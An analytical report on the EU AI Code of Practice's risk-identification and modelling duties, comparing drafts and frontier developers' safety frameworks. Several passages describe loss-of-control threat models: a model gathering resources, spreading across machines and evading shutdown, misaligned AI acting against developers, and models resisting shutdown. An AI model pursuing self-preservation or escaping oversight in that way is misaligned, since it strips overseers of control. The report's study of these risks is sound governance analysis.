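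These additions fit the objections of civil society groups, who feared that providers would choose which risks to examine, and of members of the European Parliament, who rejected the narrow approach. Given the timing, this pressure probably had some effect, although nothing in the final text confirms it. The critics did not get discrimination back on the mandatory list.

The final text requires providers to consider more potential systemic risks than the third draft did, but it also makes it harder for a risk to qualify and gives providers a clearer legal ground for rejecting one. In the first draft, the section on the "nature" of systemic risks described how a risk might unfold, including who drives it, whether anyone intends it and whether it is visible. By the third draft, in March, the same heading covered six unranked considerations for selecting risks, one of which was whether a risk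 is specific to advanced capabilities. The final text makes that specificity one of three essential characteristics.

Earlier drafts also show how the circular cross-reference between Measures 2.1 and 3.1 arose. In the third draft, the identification measure had its own list of evidence, such as research on the risk, information on similar models, and the views of experts and affected groups. The final Measure 2.1 refers to the methods in Measure 3.1 instead. The drafters probably wanted to avoid two overlapping lists and created the circle by accident.

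The first draft's list of methods included literature reviews, competitor analysis, forecasts and participatory research. The March draft added web searches and reviews of training data, and the final text in July added examples such as searching for data poisoning.

### Why the performance indicators disappeared

A key performance indicator (KPI) was meant to be a measurable sign that a signatory had met a measure. The first draft set out a structure for KPIs but left most of them blank, and the AI Office asked respondents which KPI they would add to each measure. In the second draft, the chairs proposed many, often with targets:

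- 100% of identified risks have a tier at which the risk becomes unacceptable
- 100% of identified risks have a comparison with and without mitigations
- 100% of risk tiers not yet reached have an estimated timeline
- every six months, the provider repeats all evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier and 50% of those relevant to lower tiers

Three months later the chairs removed every KPI and told readers not to expect them in the final Code. They dropped the KPI for model-independent information because it was "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning a provider could hit the target without achieving its purpose. They gave the same reason for dropping several KPIs on model evaluations. They also rejected a KPI based on engineering hours because it did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would not have been sufficient.

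The third draft does not attribute the removal to any group. The chairs had asked for feedback on the KPIs, so respondents may well have objected, but the recorded argument comes from the chairs.

The argument is a good one for identification, because a KPI calculated as a share of identified risks rewards providers for identifying fewer. A provider that identifies four risks and defines an unacceptable tier for each scores 100%. A provider that identifies ten and defines the tiers for nine scores only 90%, even though it has done more than twice as much work.

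Less was lost in the removal than it appears, because a target of 100% of identified risks is equivalent to a duty that applies to each of them, and the final Code has such duties. Measure 4.1 requires tiers or other acceptance criteria for each identified risk, and Measure 7.3 requires the comparison with and without mitigations.

The AI Office lost more when the chairs deleted a sentence from the second draft in March. The sentence asked providers, where possible, to define risk tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which contradicted the chairs' decision to let each provider define its own tiers. A common scale would have eased the comparison problem that GovAI found in biological evaluations.

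### One scenario, or an appropriate number

The duty to write scenarios first appeared in the third draft. The chairs wanted it to help providers understand each selected risk and to link identification more closely to analysis. The draft measure was more specific than the final Code. It required at least one scenario for every selected risk, and each scenario had to include the risk's sources and pathways to harm. Providers also had to consider reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful".

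In July, the drafters replaced all of this with the word "appropriate" and published no explanation. The change had opposite effects on quantity and content.

Under the earlier wording, a provider could have treated "at least one" as a target and written one scenario per risk. The final text still requires a scenario for each risk, but the provider has to justify the number by what the assessment requires. Because the drafters removed "at least one", it is harder to argue that one scenario is normally enough.

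Removing the required contents loosened the duty. Under the third draft, the AI Office could have rejected a scenario because it lacked a pathway. It now has to argue that a scenario without one is not appropriate. It could also have used the deleted wording on negligent misuse to challenge scenario sets that cover only deliberate attacks. The deleted list has no legal force, but a provider can still use it as a quick check of its own scenarios.

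### A stricter standard for modelling, without a duty to quantify

The rules on modelling tightened the most. In the third draft, risk modelling and threat modelling were two possible ways to develop scenarios, and the chairs noted that neither was mandatory. The final Measure 3.3 requires modelling for every identified risk, using methods that are at least state of the art.

The final text also sets a higher standard for "state of the art". Under the March draft, a method could qualify if "relevant industry consensus" considered it to reflect the forefront of research, technology and practical experience. The final text, published in July, makes agreement among providers part of the definition of "best practice" instead, and defines the state of the art as going beyond it. This explains the odd phrase "beyond best practice", which seems intended to prevent providers from setting their own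 standard by agreeing with one another.

The final definition also dropped two powers that the third draft gave the AI Office. The Office could have confirmed in guidance that a method was state of the art, and any evaluation method it listed as insufficient would have automatically failed to qualify. The Code must still be read in line with the Office's guidance, but a provider has more room to dispute a negative judgement.

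The final text requires less quantification than the first draft, although its modelling standard is higher. The first draft required providers to identify the probability of a risk materialising through each pathway, and to attach indicators to the capabilities and other factors behind it. In the third draft, the chairs "re-introduced" such indicators as quantitative metrics, which providers had to use their best efforts to apply to the four selected risks. That draft also required quantitative estimates "where possible and appropriate". The final text contains neither requirement, and Measure 3.4 accepts a purely qualitative estimate.

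The drafters wrote a qualified version of a general duty to quantify, then removed it. That removal is the strongest evidence from the drafts that the Code contains no such duty, though a draft cannot override the final text.

### An exemption that grew

Most fixed numbers disappeared between the drafts, but the six-month reassessment interval returned. The second draft required reassessment at least that often. The chairs dropped the interval in March to avoid "unnecessary work", and the final Code restored it for the most capable models, with exceptions.

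The exemption for models resembling earlier ones also changed. When the chairs introduced it in the third draft, they warned that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. They limited the exemption to models derived directly from an earlier one, for example by fine-tuning. It applied only if the earlier model had passed a full assessment under the Code and the provider could not reasonably foresee any "new or different" scenario for the later one.

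| Condition | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the models | Direct derivation | None required |
| Earlier model's assessment | Full process under the Code | Full process, or release before the Code's publication |
| Scenarios | None that are "new or different" | None that are "materially different" |
| Benchmark scores | No higher, within a negligible margin | The same, but the provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk |

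All four conditions became easier to meet. This benefits providers most, since the exemption spares them external testing, but no document shows that they asked for this wording. The drafters kept some protection. A provider must have no other reasonable grounds to think the earlier model's risks are unacceptable, and it must allow a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison.

The added word "materially" deserves a reviewer's closest attention. Under the March wording, an attack on hospitals through a new kind of supplier might have ended the exemption simply because it differed from earlier scenarios. Now a provider can reply that a vague older scenario already covers it.

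## Developers' threat modelling before 2025, measured against the Code

By the time the Code's first draft came out in November 2024, three developers had published detailed policies on catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2023) issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it in October 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in May 2024.

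METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the three policies and finds the same mechanism in each. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model gets close to this "capability threshold", the developer adds protections, or stops if it can't add them in time. Setting a threshold requires some threat modelling to decide which abilities are dangerous and how they lead to harm. The developers published their thresholds but little of the reasoning behind them.

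Most of the industry had made only a general promise. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They undertook to assess their models' risks before release, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The commitments do not name any particular risk, so each company could choose its own. The closest they come to requiring scenarios is that the thresholds must be accompanied by "specific examples of situations" in which a model would pose intolerable risk. Of the 16, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a detailed policy when METR wrote its comparison, so almost all the evidence about practice before 2025 comes from them.

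### How the three developers chose their risks

Anthropic and OpenAI expressly limited their policies to catastrophes. Anthropic's 2023 policy covers events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI set a similar threshold, while Google DeepMind referred more loosely to "severe risks". None of the three policies includes discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots among its risks.

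In 2023, Anthropic focused on the catastrophes that it thought most likely to come first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. The second condition is practical, but it may lead a developer to leave out a serious risk because it is hard to measure. Similarly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) recognised in a footnote that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitment about them, because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". The Code, by contrast, requires signatories to analyse harmful manipulation even if it is poorly understood.

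OpenAI looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision. It chose cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, and acknowledged that it kept the list short partly for efficiency. Tests of these four abilities can cover many scenarios, but they would miss an unforeseen scenario that involves none of the four.

OpenAI therefore added a process for "unknown unknowns". Its Preparedness team had to watch for new kinds of catastrophic risk, partly by monitoring how people misused its products, and argue for adding them to the list. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team also asked the public for ideas about unusual but plausible risks, and offered $25,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models to each of the ten best submissions. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, the speaker argued that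 people in a room will never think of some of these risks, so a company has to release models carefully and learn from what users do.

That is probably right about some risks, but it does not replace the search before release that Measure 2.1 requires. OpenAI's sample scorecard, which it labelled as purely illustrative, has a row for unknown unknowns rated "low", although nobody can rate a risk that has not been identified.

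Google DeepMind identified the main paths through which a model could cause harm in a given field, then worked out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. It had done this for four fields in what it called a preliminary analysis.

| Risk in the Code | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | One threshold | Four levels, from low to critical | Biology only; other tests exist outside the framework |
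| Cyber offence | Under investigation, no threshold | Four levels | Two thresholds |
| Loss of control | Threshold for automating AI research, with an earlier checkpoint for autonomy | Four levels of "model autonomy" | Thresholds for autonomy and AI research, both described as misuse |
| Harmful manipulation | Left out | Four levels of "persuasion" | Left out |

METR lists autonomous replication and automated AI research among the threats that all three developers cover, but the policies differ more than this suggests. Google DeepMind's policy discussed people misusing an autonomous model and left "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against humans, to a future version. OpenAI and Anthropic considered models that act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI, for instance, wanted dependable evidence that a model at the highest risk level would not start dangerous tasks on its own.

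### How much they wrote about the path to harm

Anthropic came closest to describing a scenario in the Code's sense. Its 2023 policy sets out three steps for CBRN and cyber risks. Staff first define the threat: the potential attacker, their goal, method and target, the likelihood of an attack, and its consequences. They then work out which improvements in a model's abilities would make that threat significantly worse than it is today. They design tests only after these two steps, just as the Code puts scenarios before evaluations.

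Anthropic began with biology and planned to define the threats through a written report and workshops with biosecurity experts. It said it was not yet publishing this work but would share what was useful and safe with parties such as other developers. It acknowledged that experts disagreed at every step, including about which threat models were right.

The October 2024 revision made threat modelling a condition for keeping the existing safeguards. For each threshold, Anthropic had to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential combinations of actor, attack pathway, harm and capability bottleneck, meaning an ability that attackers lack and a model might supply. It also had to argue that it had not overlooked any threat model with substantial risk. The duty applied when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the full process, for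 example through a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms.

As written, this standard is demanding, and it states what a scenario must contain more clearly than Measure 2.2 does. But the policy does not include a completed map. Anthropic also kept a list of the specific CBRN capabilities that worried it. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

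OpenAI's framework ends with a section called "Example Scenarios". The first scenario describes an internal process: a new model scores "high" on persuasion, an advisory group accepts the evidence, and the company's leadership decides on safeguards. It does not describe the model persuading anyone. OpenAI's reasons for each risk level are more useful. For instance, it argued that ways of breaking into well-defended systems are scarce, so a model that found them unaided would help attackers of many skill levels. This argument identifies an actor and a bottleneck, but no victims, defences or warning signs.

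Google DeepMind wrote a short paragraph of this kind for each threshold. It explained, for example, that many non-experts cannot make biological weapons because they lack knowledge, and that a model could fill the gap with plausible strategies or detailed instructions. A threat modeller would still have to supply the remaining steps that lead to harm.

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret, because a detailed scenario about a biological weapon is partly a plan for making one. The absence of such a scenario from a public policy is therefore weak evidence that nobody wrote one. The case for secrecy is less convincing for automated AI research, where a developer could describe quite a lot without helping a criminal.

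### Evidence and publication

Anthropic said it chose which risks to cover by drawing on commissioned research reports, discussions with experts, forecasters, public research, and conversations with other companies. Most of these are also among the methods in the Code's Measure 3.1. The main sources in the measure that Anthropic did not name are incident records and the views of affected people. OpenAI relied more on monitoring its own products for misuse, and planned sustained research on how dangerous abilities grow as models get larger. Google DeepMind said its framework was based on "preliminary research" but did not describe that research.

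Anthropic chose a better baseline than the Code requires. In 2023 it decided to measure a model's added risk against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The 2024 revision set the CBRN baseline as the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic admitted that this is hard to test. People in an experiment can't easily use the internet as it was in 2023, and they have probably learned things from AI since then.

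Developers shared assessment results mainly inside their own companies. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's staff wrote a Capability Report for the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If those two decided to release the model, they shared the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside advisory body. Anthropic also promised to publish a summary. OpenAI's team reported every month to an internal advisory group, the leadership and the board. Google DeepMind was still exploring whom to alert if a model reached a threshold, and did not expect to have its framework fully in place until early 2025.

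### What threat modelling looked like in practice

The best-documented study of the period is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Everyone had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

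Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that nobody yet knew how large a gain would be dangerous. Only the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so the table does not show that models help experts more than students.

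With about 25 people in each group, OpenAI's study could reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought OpenAI's conclusion might go further than its results supported. Walsh had the same objection to a study in which RAND, a US research organisation, asked small groups to plan a biological attack and concluded that language models did not increase the risk. The groups had produced only plans, which are just one part of an attack. OpenAI similarly noted that its own study did not test whether anyone could physically make anything. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which joined OpenAI for follow-up work, also noted that the earlier experiments covered written tasks.

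OpenAI's experiment was careful for its time. It had a control group, blind scoring and a model with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI listed the weaknesses. But it was incomplete as threat modelling. The five stages form a path from an idea to an attack, and OpenAI did not combine them into an estimate of how much GPT-4 raised the chance of completing the whole path. That would have been difficult because OpenAI gave each task a different biological agent to avoid teaching participants too much.

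The missing step can matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a 50% chance of completing each of the five stages, and a model raises each chance to 55%. The chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 5.0%, an increase of about 60%. An experiment with 25 people in each group would almost never detect the five-percentage-point gain at any one stage. A provider that stopped at "no significant effect" could therefore miss a large change in the overall risk, which is why Measure 3.3 calls for modelling as well as tests.

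Anthropic's tests for autonomy, in the appendix to its 2023 policy, show how threat modelling worked for loss of control. Anthropic worried that a model might gather resources, move through computer systems, and survive while avoiding shutdown. With advice from ARC Evals (later METR), it chose test tasks that were simpler than this full scenario and that a human expert could do in two to eight hours. One was to build a program that spreads to poorly protected machines on a closed network, and another was an ordinary piece of web programming.

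A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, each with a budget of about $1,000. It reached the warning level if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate would probably be easy to improve. But such a model has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts at any one task, and so failing the task.

Anthropic also trained the tested model to be as helpful as possible so that it would not refuse. This suits a test of capability but gives no evidence about propensity. The tests covered the first of the five links in a loss-of-control model. Anthropic also assumed that no human would step in, which amounts to assuming the fourth link, a failure of oversight.

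In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating this level of autonomy as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a checkpoint for further testing. It had come to believe that a model at that level would not need the stronger safeguards. As a reviewer would hope, the company changed its rule when its view of the threat changed. But it shared its conclusion without the analysis behind it, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had relaxed the rule for a good reason.

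### The comparison, duty by duty

In the table below, "met" and "partly met" describe what a public document commits the developer to or shows it doing. "Unknown" means the work may exist but the document does not show it. "Absent" applies only where the developer itself postponed the work. The measures come from Zacherl's copy of the final Code, which none of the three developers could have read at the time.

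| Duty | Anthropic: policy of October 2024 | OpenAI: framework of December 2023 | Google DeepMind: framework of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended identification (2.1) | Partly met: must argue that it has overlooked no serious threat model | Partly met: "unknown unknowns" process | Unknown: expects to add fields, describes no search |
| Four specified risks (2.1) | Partly met: no commitment on persuasion | Met, as a list of topics | Partly met: no persuasion, misaligned AI deferred |
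| Model-independent evidence (3.1) | Partly met: names its sources, not their content | Partly met: misuse monitoring, research, trends | Unknown: "preliminary research" |
| Scenarios for each risk (2.2) | Unknown: commits to mapping threats, shows no map | Unknown: staff envisioned scenarios, framework omits them | Unknown: "main paths" identified, only summaries given |
| State-of-the-art modelling (3.3) | Unknown: no method named for paths to catastrophe | Unknown: risk levels "speculative", no method named | Absent: greater precision left to future versions |
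| Documentation (7 and 10) | Partly met: Capability Reports and public summaries | Partly met: monthly internal reports and a scorecard | Unknown: no risk report described |

The table's only "met" rating is generous. OpenAI's four categories match the Code's specified risks by subject, but its CBRN levels are about people creating threats, so they leave out laboratory accidents. The later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has only three tracked categories, so it no longer matches the Code's list.

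Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher marks for open-ended identification also need a qualification. Both companies were looking for further catastrophic risks, while the Code requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, public health and society as a whole. A company could therefore have followed OpenAI's process perfectly without discussing discrimination.

The row on scenarios is the most uncertain because Anthropic's biology report is not public. The report could contain several complete scenarios, or it could be a long discussion of laboratory techniques. An outsider would have to take the company's word to mark the duty "met", but the report's secrecy does not prove that the work is "absent".

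It is fairer to judge the modelling of 2024 by the methods available then than by those researchers published at the end of 2025. Fault trees and event trees were already decades old. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with British government guidance, recommended defining risk thresholds as an absolute risk above a baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. To use such a threshold, a developer has to trace the full path to the harm and estimate the harm's probability. None of the three frameworks has a threshold of this kind.

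### Did the Code only write down what leaders already did?

On one reading, much of the Code would have been familiar to a company that had kept all the promises developers made before 2025. Anthropic's list of actors, pathways, bottlenecks and harms resembles the Code's systemic risk scenarios, and OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns" resembles the open-ended risk identification in Measure 2.1. OpenAI also planned to rate each risk before and after safeguards, much as Measure 7.3 requires. Anthropic's Capability Report resembles the Code's Model Report but has a smaller readership. Even the Seoul definition of frontier AI, as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, is close to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

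*Mapping Industry Practices*, a 2025 study by Stelling and others, is the obvious source here because it compares developers' practices with the measures in the Code's third draft. The final Code is stricter than that draft on both risk modelling and the search for other risks, so a practice that matched the draft might fall short of the final text. The study may also draw on frameworks that companies wrote for the February 2025 summit, when two drafts of the Code were already public, so the Code may have influenced some of the practices that resemble it. A precedent for a measure shows that somebody thought it feasible, but doesn't show that they did it well.

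The other reading is that the Code requires something no developer had shown. A provider must take each identified risk through the whole sequence, from evidence to scenario to model to estimate, and give the results to a regulator. Before 2025, developers had published parts of that sequence for a few risks. OpenAI divided the biological threat into stages and reported test scores, but did not estimate the whole path. For autonomy, Anthropic described a threat and a set of tasks but published nothing on how often a model might act that way.

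The companies also kept more freedom than a signatory has. Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's leadership could make decisions without its advisory group, but the board could overrule them.

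The first reading is more convincing for the individual steps, and the second for the sequence as a whole. No single developer had publicly committed to every step, and the steps they shared were the tests and thresholds, which come late in the process. The unpublished files could change this assessment for some risks. If Anthropic's biology report estimated the likelihood and consequences of each threat, as the 2023 policy intended, then at least one company was doing something close to the Code's risk modelling before drafting began. That would still be a precedent for only one catastrophic risk, not for applying the same method to discrimination or public mental health.

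## What signatories have published since the Code

Developers' public documents cover more risks than they did before the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared twelve companies' safety policies and found that only Google DeepMind's covered all four of CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, which the study groups with loss of control. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published documents that cover all four risks the Code specifies. They have published much less about their scenarios and risk models.

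### Separate documents for regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic now have two frameworks each, a voluntary one and one for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic (2026), its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation.

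On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework under the California law and the public summary of its Framework under the Code. Google has kept a single document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team tentatively welcomes that choice and sees no need for the separate documents at the other two companies.

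xAI assesses the four risks in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.

| Developer and document | Risks beyond the specified four | Identification process | Scenarios or pathways | Estimates of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | None | Names whose advice it takes, but not the steps | Says it has scenarios; publishes capability tiers | Says it estimates three of the four; gives no figures |
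| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None, but says it keeps looking | Describes the steps and the kinds of evidence | Says it has scenarios for each risk domain | None in the 2025 version |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None; studies discrimination, child safety and elections separately | Lists methods, such as consulting experts | Discusses threat models in its Risk Reports | An overall risk level in each Risk Report |
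| xAI, April 2026 | None listed | No search for new risks in its 2025 framework | Five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon in its 2025 framework | None in its 2025 framework |

The entries on 2025 frameworks come from Stelling and colleagues.

Google's account of how it identifies risks is the closest to the Code. Google first identifies potential risks, then analyses their characteristics to decide which could be significant or severe. It considers its models' capabilities, propensities and affordances, its own lists of risks, and outside research. The order and much of the vocabulary match Measure 2.1. A footnote on the work that informed the framework links to British government guidance, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry body, but not to the Code. In this account, Google also doesn't name any risk that it considered and rejected.

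Reports on individual models contain many test results, but these are not risk estimates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate in resisting one kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate is about 18 times lower, but expected harm also depends on the number of attacks and the damage each one does.

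The card also reports tests of whether Astra encourages emotional reliance in users under 18, a risk outside the four specified ones. OpenAI treats this as product safety, and its Frontier Governance Framework does not list emotional dependence as a systemic risk. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI considered and rejected it under Measure 2.1 or never considered it.

Astra also seems to have reached the highest cyber risk tier OpenAI has published. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its voluntary framework, and that level is defined in almost the same words as Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in its May Frontier Governance Framework. METR notes in its sample Framework that each risk should have at least one tier beyond the developer's current models, so OpenAI needs a fourth tier or some other criterion for accepting the risk.

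### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

In a study at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

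The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these groups, for an average of 34%, the highest overall score. The risk identification group covers how a company classifies known risks and justifies leaving some out, how it searches for unknown ones, and how it models the path to harm.

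| Company | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| Meta (has not signed the Code) | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 54% |

The last row shows what a company could score by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. Mistral AI is missing from the table because it had not published the framework it promised at the Seoul summit. It signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a Framework for any of its models with systemic risk, whether or not it publishes one.

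All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on searching for unknown risks. Amazon suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, but no company described a process for finding them.

Meta had the best score for risk modelling, 41%, although it refused to sign the Code. It published a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent. In one, an AI system carries out an entire cyberattack on a large company with up-to-date software and strong login protection, far more cheaply or quickly than criminals could before. xAI came second with 31%, mainly for setting out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%, and none of the twelve published a probability or severity for its risk models.

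Most companies also gave no reason for leaving out risks such as harmful manipulation. Cohere, which had the lowest overall score, did explain that it excluded nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating models because it considered research on their likelihood too immature. A signatory could not drop a specified risk for that reason, but because Cohere stated it, outsiders can at least dispute it.

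The scores warrant some caution. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers checked only whether a commitment was present and did not assess its quality. They also ignored system cards, which is partly why Meta scored slightly higher than Google. On another index, AI Lab Watch, Google scored 20% and Meta 5%.

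The low scores also do not show that the Code has failed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight developers' policies with the Code's measures, dates Anthropic's policy to May 2025 and OpenAI's to April, before the final Code. Stelling and colleagues scored the same Anthropic policy, which they chose over the newer compliance framework because it was more comprehensive, and they finished before Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. For these two companies, the Stelling study is better evidence of what they did before the Code than of what they did afterwards.

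### OpenAI on manipulation, before and after signing

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk levels for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, five weeks after the third draft of the Code made manipulation one of the four risks that signatories would have to assess. It restored the category in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation".

| Passage | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
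| Status | Persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" | One of four systemic risks |
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Outside advice | Academics, experts, industry bodies, the US government and its partners | Adds the European Commission |
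| Main response | Usage rules, investigations of misuse, action by society as a whole | Safeguards around the model, such as monitoring after release |
| Risk tiers | None | None; the approach "remains exploratory" |
| Probability and severity | No estimate | No estimate yet, unlike the other three risks |

In the 2025 document, OpenAI tracked a capability only if its risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It cited its definition of severe harm when it excluded persuasion but did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, which made the exclusion hard to challenge.

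OpenAI's 2026 definition is narrower than the Code's. It keeps the phrase about strategic distortion of behaviour but omits beliefs and high-stakes decision-makers. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion, so a model that misleads one finance minister would fit the Code's definition better.

OpenAI links the whole document to the Code and the California law, but does not say why it brought manipulation back. The Code is the most likely reason. Anthropic did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, in a post about the California law, but its description of the same framework included it by July 2026. Google had added the category in September 2025, two months after the final Code, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*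 (2025). All three companies had treated the risk differently, but included it within about a year of the final text.

OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk but, by its own account, still had no estimate of its probability and severity in May 2026, although Measure 3.4 requires at least a qualitative one. It argues that monitoring after release often works better against this risk than testing before release. When OpenAI dropped the category, an AI safety researcher quoted anonymously by Fortune (2025) similarly described manipulation as harder to test for and less clear-cut than weapons or cyberattacks.

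That is a fair argument about where to put safeguards, but it does not remove the duty to estimate the risk. OpenAI could make a rough estimate from reach, effect and persistence. Testing before release is also possible. Google DeepMind (2026) bases its manipulation tests, including those for Gemini 3 Pro, on its research into manipulation.

OpenAI's new financial threshold for severe harm is at least a hundred times lower than the 2025 one, but the upper two tiers for CBRN and cyber offence use nearly the same wording as the old "High" and "Critical" levels. If OpenAI had derived the tiers from a model of the path to harm, a much lower threshold would probably have changed them. OpenAI seems more likely to have carried the old levels over into the new document.

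### Why the public documents are thin

The AI Office has fuller versions of the public summaries, which explains part of the gap. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so it presumably has results it left out of its summary. This does not explain the gap for manipulation, because OpenAI says it has no such estimate.

Companies have good reason to keep hazardous biological details secret, but they can still publish the outline of a pathway, as xAI and Meta have done. They have even less reason to keep their search for other risks secret, since nobody could build a weapon from a list of the risks a company rejected.

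Fear of legal liability may also keep the documents vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a precise commitment is riskier than a vague one. They also report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The timing does not prove a motive, but the removal left outsiders with one less way to hold xAI to its commitments.

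Some of the work, including that on manipulation, is unfinished. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and is still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks. A serious search for risks beyond the specified four is the work most likely to be missing altogether. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI could each describe such a search without helping an attacker, yet none lists a fifth systemic risk.

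### What providers say about the burden

Anthropic has presented the Code as close to its existing practice. In explaining its decision to sign, it wrote that the Code's Frameworks "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and it asked for rules that leave companies room to adapt. For US federal law, it has asked for "flexible, lightweight requirements". The overlap is partial, since Anthropic's compliance framework covers manipulation but its voluntary policy has no threshold for it.

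Google signed with more reservations. In July 2025, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets. A detailed risk model could contain such secrets, but a signatory may remove them from the public summary, so mainly the AI Office would see them.

Meta refused to sign that same month. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Neither objection was specifically about scenarios or modelling, and Meta's framework was the strongest of the twelve on modelling.
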